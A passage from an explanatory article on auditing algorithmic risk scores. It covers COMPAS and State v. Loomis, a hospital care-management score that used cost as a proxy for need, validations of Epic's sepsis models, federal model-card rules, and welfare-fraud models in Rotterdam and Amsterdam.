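| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
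| Flagged people who reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the error did not affect that group. The share of reoffenders whom COMPAS missed barely changes, because the 998 had scores much like those of the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's defence is slightly weaker, because the difference in PPV between black and white defendants grows from about 4 percentage points to 6, and about half of all flagged defendants did not reoffend. Northpointe had used ProPublica's files in its own analysis without noticing the mistake.

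Other sampling questions remain open. ProPublica also dropped the last 756 people on its list, and Barenstein could not find out why. The county's original file contains unusually few assessments from June and July 2013. Results from one Florida county also may not hold elsewhere.

The analysis has weaknesses too. Critics pointed out that the score ProPublica tested may have been meant for probation decisions, and that COMPAS has a separate score for the risk of missing a court date. But Broward used COMPAS mainly for decisions before trial, so testing it there was reasonable. The regression is easier to fault because its published table sorts defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A 26-year-old and a 44-year-old count as the same age, so if black defendants were younger within a band, an effect of age could look like an effect of race.

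The data had errors that nobody could fully repair. At the error rate ProPublica found in its sample, around 270 of the 7,214 people would have the wrong criminal record. Florida's records might also miss a defendant who moved away and was arrested in another state. These problems affect more than the original audit, because researchers adopted the files as a standard test for new methods of making algorithms fair. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns that such datasets contain many measurement errors and biases, and that papers often use them without considering how the criminal justice process produced the records.

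### Trying to reconstruct the formula

After ProPublica tested the scores COMPAS produced, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS calculated them. They started with Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gave the violence score as a weighted sum of five things: age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, and history of noncompliance, such as breaking probation. The guide did not give the weights, but it showed that the first two lower the score and the other three raise it.

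The researchers reasoned that a defendant with no earlier record, arrested for the first time, should have the lowest possible score for their age, because everything else in the formula would be at its minimum. If they plotted every defendant's raw score against age, the lower edge of the points should therefore show what age alone contributed. Under the published formula, that edge would be a straight line.

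The lower edge of the general scores curved downward with age, falling by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 points a year from there to 50, and 0.021 points a year after that. The edge of the violence scores fell more steeply among the youngest defendants, by about 0.2 points a year up to age 22. The method works only if, at most ages, at least one person has the minimum on every other component. The researchers could check this for some of the criminal-history items, but not for items missing from the public records.

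They then subtracted the age curve and tried to use criminal history to predict what was left, but the predictions were poor. The researchers had all four items on criminal involvement and eight of the nine on violence, but none of the 12 on education and work and none of the 10 on substance abuse. COMPAS might give those missing items a lot of weight. The researchers might have had faulty criminal records or calculated the items differently from the sheriff's staff. The staff might also have calculated some scores inconsistently. Without the inputs, Rudin and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

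The same gap limits their conclusions about race. Adding race to their most accurate model of the remaining general score reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506 points. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for, contrary to ProPublica's regression. They also showed that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, since black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger. This weakens the case that unequal false positive rates reveal something specific to COMPAS, but it does not show how the missing questions about work and drugs affect black defendants' scores.

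Some individual scores looked wrong. One man whose record included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery had a score of 1, the lowest possible. Staff might have mistyped his record or left part of it out, but an outsider cannot rerun the calculation to find out. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about three in four forms with 137 items will contain at least one mistake. The violence score uses at most 26 of the items, so at most about 23% of forms would have an error that could affect it. A public formula lets someone recalculate the score once they find a mistake, but it does not prevent mistakes. In California, a typing mistake in a simple, open scoring system contributed to the release of a man who then killed a bystander.

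In 2020, two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied that the formula in the guide was a "clearly informal description" written for practitioners, and that the details of how COMPAS transforms its variables were beyond the guide's scope. They also pointed out that the researchers had counted charges where COMPAS counts arrests, and that models supposedly without age still included age at first arrest. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker took the first point as a near-admission that they had been right about the curve. When they repeated part of the analysis with arrests, criminal history showed a somewhat clearer relationship to the score, so Northpointe's correction mattered. The researchers could have used arrests from the start if the company had published the definition.

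Northpointe also said that every agency using COMPAS had full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. If so, the secrecy applied to defendants and outside researchers, and a county or state using the tool could have commissioned a much better audit than ProPublica's.

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, challenged that secrecy in court. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse charged him in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him as high risk. The judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

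Loomis wanted to know how COMPAS weighed the factors and turned them into a score, which Northpointe treated as a trade secret. He argued that the secrecy violated his right to due process, because a defendant is entitled to a sentence based on accurate information and he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score described groups of people rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

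The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the questions and answers in his report, since the answers came from his own statements and public records, and that the judge had seen no more of the formula than he had. The score was also only one of several reasons for the sentence, and the judge had said the sentence would have been the same without it. The court accepted the use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate. In ProPublica's Broward data, for example, 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women.

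The court did bar judges from using COMPAS to determine how severe a sentence should be, and said they should explain that it is only one of many factors, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). Any report containing the scores must warn judges that the company has kept the weights secret and that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

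The ruling lets a defendant check the inputs but not the calculation, and the case of Glenn Rodríguez shows why that may not be enough. After a parole board turned him down, he found a mistake on his COMPAS form. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. The court also relied on judges' discretion, but the legal scholar Brandon Garrett objected that a judge who does not know the weights understands the score no better than the defence does. If COMPAS has already given a young man a high score largely because of his age, a judge who then treats his youth as a further sign of risk counts it twice.

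When Loomis was sentenced, COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study of how well it worked on people in Wisconsin. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' memo *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (January 2016) announced a change to local norms only after more than four years of statewide use. Norms determine how a raw score is converted to a number from 1 to 10, so the same answers can put a person in a different risk band when the comparison group changes. Local norms do not show whether people in the top band reoffend more often, which requires a validation study with follow-up records.

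### COMPAS in 2025 and 2026

COMPAS remained in use after the audit and the court case. In 2025 the Wisconsin Department of Corrections still used it from a prisoner's intake onwards, and the results influenced which programmes people joined and how staff supervised them after release. The vendor, equivant, has since released a successor, COMPAS-R Core. In *Behind-the-Scenes*, equivant explains that the original tool had gone through many updates since 1996 as methods and agencies' requirements changed. ProPublica's error rates describe scores from 2013 and 2014, so an agency using a later version needs new evidence.

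Critics now argue that courts do not need a secret formula. Garrett and Rudin (2024) contend that black-box models perform worse in criminal justice, where records are full of errors, and that judges and lawyers can detect those errors only if they can follow how a model reaches its result. One published alternative predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Rudin's group has found that such simple models predict about as well as complicated ones on several datasets, including Broward's. A defendant could check such a rule by hand, but it would still be based on arrest data and subject to the conflict between fairness measures.

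Researchers with a jail's cooperation can test COMPAS without reconstructing it. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a University of New Mexico study, uses four years of jail data to test whether COMPAS predicts misconduct in custody. Researchers have studied this use much less than the prediction of new crimes after release.

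## Hospital risk scores tested on hospitals' own records

A hospital that buys a risk score can test it far more easily than ProPublica could test COMPAS. Its own files contain the information behind each score, the score, and what later happened to the patient. The hospital therefore doesn't need to know the vendor's formula to do an external validation, which is a test of a model on people and records that weren't used to build it. Researchers have tested two widely used products this way. One predicted its target accurately, but the target was a poor stand-in for what hospitals cared about. The other performed much worse than its vendor had reported.

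### A score that chose patients for extra care

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial scores to find candidates. By industry estimates, such scores are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital. The hospital's system automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for enrolment. For patients between the 55th percentile and that cut-off, the hospital prompted their doctors to consider the programme.

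The researchers had data on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. For each patient, they had the risk score and the previous year's insurance claims used to calculate it, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. Race was not an input. They also had the patient's costs and health in the year the score was meant to predict, and they knew the target variable was the patient's total medical spending.

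The researchers first compared the health of black and white patients who had the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, these patients should have been about equally ill. But at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8.

A count of diagnoses treats mild and severe illness alike, so the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers used earlier medical studies to calculate that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%. Several further tests ruled out the possibility that the programme had greatly distorted the comparison by improving the health of patients with high scores.

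To measure how much this mattered for selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a score with no racial gap in health. They repeatedly swapped a white patient above the cut-off with a sicker black patient below it, until black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the disparity was, but a better model would not necessarily reach the same figure, because the swaps relied on illness that nobody could have known about in advance and never brought in sick white patients from below the cut-off.

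### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

The cause was the choice of target. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but a patient may still struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Doctors may also treat black patients differently, and some black patients distrust the health system. In one trial the paper cites, black patients randomly assigned to a black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

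Suppose two patients have the same four conditions. One sees a doctor whenever she needs to and will cost $9,000 next year. The other misses appointments because he cannot leave work, and will cost $7,200. Even a model that predicts both costs perfectly would rank her above him, and with a cut-off of $8,000, only she would get the extra care.

This model would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A given score therefore meant roughly the same future cost for both groups, much as Northpointe argued that a COMPAS flag meant roughly the same risk of arrest for black and white defendants. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

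Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want auditors to ask who chose a system's objective, what alternatives they considered, and why the recorded quantity represents the real goal. These questions are part of checking analytic appropriateness, and an auditor cannot answer them by comparing predictions with the chosen target, however much data the auditor has.

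The vendor had reasons to predict costs. Insurance claims record them in detail, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar models. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, care-management programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, but they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to prevent emergencies can therefore choose among several targets for its model to predict.

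### What a different target changed

The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same inputs and differed only in what they were trained to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
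|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones. It also nearly doubled the share of black patients among those ranked as highest risk. All three models look reasonable by the usual performance measures, so a vendor could defend any of them. A reviewer therefore needs to see which target the vendor chose and why.

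Doctors' discretion did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the hospital had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, 26.9% would have been black.

The researchers had no contact with the vendor until they had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. When they shared the results, the vendor repeated the analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the vendor then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

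The vendor's replication addressed the most obvious sampling objection, that one hospital might be unusual, but neither dataset covered people without insurance. Privacy law still prevents outsiders from checking the original records, so the team published its code and an artificial dataset with similar statistical properties. The 84% reduction comes from a test on past records, and when the paper appeared, the team and the vendor were still working on a version for hospitals to use.

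### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's extreme response to an infection. One in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

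Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They used the records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 (7%) of these stays. They compared the model's scores with the patients' outcomes and found an AUC of 0.63.

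At the alert threshold the researchers tested, a score of 6, the model would have flagged 6,971 hospital stays (18%). It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709 (67%). About 12% of the flagged patients therefore had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, by the study's calculation, doctors would need to evaluate 109 patients per case if they re-examined patients at every score above the threshold, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours.

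An alert is also useful only if the doctor hasn't already acted. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases.

### Why the two results differed

As with the care-management score, much of the disagreement was about the target. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which staff use differently in different hospitals, and dated its start to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that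 mattered to patients or hospitals.

The timing of the scores matters because a model can do well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The original version's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they suspect it. In another study, of 77,000 adults at the same health system, the model appeared accurate when researchers counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). By then an alert gives the doctor little new information. A hospital that tested the model without checking the times of orders and scores could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from its own records.

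Epic disputed the 2021 findings, arguing that the researchers had set a low alert threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. A lower threshold does produce more alerts, but the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The model also missed two-thirds of the cases at the researchers' threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed more.

Epic also made a stronger argument, citing a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The Michigan team had measured how well the scores ranked patients, not whether patients did better when staff received alerts. Even a mediocre score might help if it makes nurses check on patients sooner. But the association does not show that the alerts caused the reduction, since hospitals often change other parts of sepsis care when they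 introduce a new system.

### Why a model can get worse in a new hospital

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 paper, reports that results for the original model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations. The lowest figure is worse than guessing, and the highest matches the best figure Epic reported.

A risk score's accuracy can vary between hospitals partly because their patients differ. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Epic's model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. A model tested mainly on healthier people could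 therefore perform worse than expected at a large referral hospital.

As in the COMPAS dispute, a model with the same error rates will have a smaller share of correct alerts where the outcome, here sepsis, is rarer. If a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, 31% of its alerts are correct in a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, but only 11% are correct where 2% do. A vendor could report the same error rates to both hospitals, but staff in the second would get about eight false alarms for every correct alert.

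Local habits also affect what the data means. If doctors at one hospital order antibiotics as a precaution and those at another wait for test results, an antibiotic order means something different at each hospital. Conditions can also change within one hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a significant jump in sepsis alerts after the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. A validation from 2019 would not have predicted that jump.

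### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version replaced the original formula with a large set of decision trees, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. It also uses Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and organ damage, as its target. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Ethics boards at all four approved the study, though a hospital can usually switch on such a model without that approval. The researchers collected the new model's scores as the hospitals used it, and ran the old model silently in the background. To compare sites fairly, they set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis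 cases.

| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time an outside test broadly confirmed the vendor's figures. The new version performed better than the original at every site, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, the new version's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. A separate check found no major unexplained differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

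A hospital still couldn't work out from those figures how to use the model. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but would have caught fewer at Michigan, where the right threshold was 14. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up almost a third of all cases. How common such cases are depends on how quickly a hospital's laboratory works.

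The AUCs in the table also count each hospital visit once, although the model scores each patient many times (a median of 93 at Michigan). When Wong, Currey and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to handle 24 to 69 alerts per case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make any of them more accurate.

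The study has a selective-labels problem too. Its definition of sepsis required doctors to have taken a culture and given antibiotics, so it could not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated. Alerts might also have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, making the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version, which makes a large effect less likely. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results do not show how well it works without that adjustment. The study was not designed to test whether the model saves lives.

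Hospitals have been slow to replace Epic's original sepsis tool. In August 2025 Epic said 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 still had the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues add that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients.

### What vendors have had to disclose

Even a hospital with good records can test a model better if it knows what the vendor built. In January 2024, the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) published a rule requiring this information through its certification programme for health records software (ONC, 2024). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

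From January 2025, vendors of certified software that included a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes". These covered who developed and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its training data, and its known risks. Vendors also had to describe how they had validated the tool, how well it performed and how they would maintain it. Under a separate requirement, they had to manage the tool's risks. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures, often called model cards, to a nutrition label.

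Such a card could have helped with both models, but only if someone read it critically. A description of the care-management score's training data could have shown that the score was trained to predict cost. The vendor's industry regarded that as normal, so a reader would still have had to ask whether cost measured need. Epic already supplied an information sheet for its sepsis model, but the model performed much worse in the Michigan study than the sheet indicated. A hospital can use a card to see which definition of sepsis to question, but it has to test the model to find out how well it works there.

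In December 2025 ONC proposed abolishing the requirement. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. It removed only 14 criteria but still dropped the model cards, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The source attributes and the risk-management requirement remain in force until 28 December 2026.

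There is little evidence about whether hospitals used the cards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, summarises the arguments on both sides. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Most commenters on the proposal wanted to keep the cards, and some said that the real readers were the staff who buy software and oversee its safety. Both claims about readership could be true, because clinicians and these staff need different information. Neither shows how often a hospital rejected or changed a model because of what a card disclosed. The requirement had been in force for less than two years when ONC decided to end it.

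After 28 December, a hospital that wants the same information will have to ask for it in its contract. The Food and Drug Administration reviews some clinical software as medical devices, but many decision-support tools fall outside its review. For those tools, Nonalgorithmic identifies the federal rule against discrimination as the only federal safeguard left. A large health system may be able to insist on disclosure and validate the tool itself, but a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to do the first and have too few sepsis cases to measure performance precisely.

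A customer's own records can also show how often its staff disagree with a model. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, bringing the total to 84%. These figures do not establish which decisions were correct, and vendors may design such software to pass doubtful requests to a person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue to obtain the programme's records.

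## Welfare checks in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and South Africa

A hospital can test a risk score on its own patients, but people on welfare who want to know how their city scores them usually have to rely on journalists or courts. Most authorities refuse to release much. The Dutch city of Rotterdam is a rare exception, because outsiders obtained the model it used to look for benefit fraud and the model's training data.

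### How reporters obtained the Rotterdam model

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. In 2017 the city began using a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to help choose whom to investigate. The model gave everyone a score between 0 and 1, and each year officials investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to send in bank statements, but investigators visited others at home. One mother watched them search her laundry and count toothbrushes in front of her children. A small mistake could cost someone part or all of their benefits.

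Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated such models with the magazine *WIRED*. The reporters made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code.

Rotterdam released the material in stages, according to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues. It first sent the source code, a list of the inputs and their importance, its own performance tests and a handbook for its data scientists. It handed over the trained model only after about a year of negotiation, when it faced possible court action. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page of charts showing how each input's values were distributed. When the reporters looked at the code behind the charts, they found the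 individual records. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by mistake and asked the reporters to delete them. The records contained no names or postcodes, and the reporters decided that the public interest justified keeping them until publication.

The records did not show whether each investigation found a violation. The public did not get a full picture of the model until six years after its introduction, even with a cooperative city and a lucky accident, according to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023).

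### How the model worked and how reporters tested it

The training data came from 12,707 past investigations, each labelled as fraud or no fraud. The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and the length of a person's last relationship. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people through up to nine yes-or-no questions and assigned them a value. Each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones, and the software combined the 500 values into a score. Men and women could go down different branches, so having children could raise a woman's score and barely change a man's. Reading the code therefore doesn't reveal how a trait affects people's scores, and someone has to run the model to find out.

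The reporters first compared how often different groups in the training data scored in the top 10%, the level the city treated as high risk. They then in effect ran a paired test on every record. To test the effect of sex, for example, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Some inputs had to change together, since a person listed as childless cannot have two children. The reporters found more than 130 such rules. They also repeated the tests on artificial records, in case the model behaved unusually on its training data, and mostly got similar results.

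When the reporters changed only sex, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. Giving everyone poor Dutch instead of good Dutch made a high score 2.2 times as likely. Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with younger people scoring higher. Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7, but making everyone a parent of one child, with other traits unchanged, made people only 1.09 times as likely to be in that group. Most of the gap therefore came from traits that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

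The effects of different traits also added up. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high score as a profile of a single Dutch man. Some of the altered records describe unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child, so the exact ratios matter less than which profiles scored higher.

None of these figures measures how often the model was wrong. If young people broke the rules more often, an accurate model would give them higher scores. The reporters could have checked whether they did by using the investigation results, but the city refused to release them. So although the reporters had the model and its inputs, they could not calculate a false positive rate. ProPublica could calculate one for COMPAS without having the model and its inputs.

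### The three checks in Rotterdam

The training data covered only people whom the city had chosen to investigate, so it had a form of the selective-labels problem. The city had picked some at random, some after anonymous tips, and some in themed checks, such as one covering all the men in a postcode. Mixing these methods can create a false pattern. Suppose that investigators find violations in 60% of cases that start with a tip and 20% of random ones, for men and women alike. If 400 of 500 women in the data came from tips, but only 100 of 500 men did, the data will show violations by 52% of the women and 28% of the men. A model trained on this data would rate women as riskier, although the difference comes entirely from how people were selected.

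Rotterdam was better placed than most authorities to avoid this mistake because it had a random sample. About 21% of the people in that sample had broken a rule, compared with around half of those in the training data. But the city would not tell the reporters how it had chosen each person, so they could not identify the random cases.

Some groups were also very small. People under 27 made up about 7% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative dataset of this size would have included about 880 of them, but this one had only 52. Age was nevertheless the most important input, with nearly three times the influence of the next one.

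Dutch law requires people on welfare to report changes in their finances and living situation promptly, and many don't understand the process. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a *WIRED* story republished by the Pulitzer Center, explains that the analysis's target variable was a fraud label covering both honest mistakes on forms and deliberate cheating. The city had a reason to look for both, because an unreported change can leave someone with too much or too little money for months. But a model that predicts paperwork errors will tend to pick out people who struggle with Dutch paperwork, and calling the result a fraud score encourages officials to treat them as suspects.

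The city's evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks find a violation 21% of the time, the model would find one about 32% of the time, and about two out of three people investigated would still have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, called the model "essentially random guessing" after reviewing the city's accuracy chart.

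The data had flaws that an outsider could have found only with the records and their documentation. Caseworkers' impressions supplied 54 of the 315 inputs, including judgements about a person's appearance and ability to influence others. The software recorded any written comment as a 1 and a blank as a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes were used to calculate a fraud score. Half of the people had a 0 in the field for native language, and the city could not explain what the 0 meant. The model still used the field, and people with a 0 were overrepresented in the high-risk group.

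The city had suspended the model in 2021 after a critical external review, two years before the investigation was published. Officials had changed the selection of inputs four times without removing the bias. In 2021, a member of the city's government still said publicly that there was no bias in the model's input or output. After the reporters shared their results, the city accepted the overall findings, said its own tests had shown much the same, and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

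### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which new welfare applications an investigator should examine. Caseworkers made that choice at the time, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations and wanted a larger share of them to find a real problem. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* that the Pulitzer Center republished, describes the project.

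The designers used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and number of recorded addresses, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. They chose a type of model that makes it fairly easy to see how each input affects the score. The city consulted its data protection officer, a local privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, criticized the project. In response, the designers dropped several inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the project. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

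When reporters asked for the model in January 2023, Amsterdam complied at once. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests, and city staff ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this required trust, since the city could in theory have made the numbers up. It also acknowledges that staff could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results. But the reporters did get data on investigation outcomes, which they never got from Rotterdam.

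The city had to choose a definition of fairness, and decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that no group would bear more than its share of needless investigations. This measure differs from the false positive rate, which leaves out applicants whose cases did need investigation. In figures for the original model, which group appeared worse off depended on the measure used.

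| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 14% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 40% | 33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The arithmetic is the same as in the COMPAS dispute, because a higher share of non-Dutch applications were marked in the data as needing investigation.

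In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

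### Reweighting and the pilot

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, making some records count more than others. Suppose past investigations found serious problems in 40 of 100 applications from people with a Western nationality and in 60 of 100 from everyone else. If each of the 40 Western applications with problems counts as 1.25 records and each of the 60 without problems as 0.83, the Western group has a weighted total of 50 with problems and 50 without. Reversing the weights gives the non-Western group the same totals. Nationality then no longer helps to predict a problem, and inputs that only stand in for nationality become much less predictive.

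On the old applications, this almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and the city's internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew.

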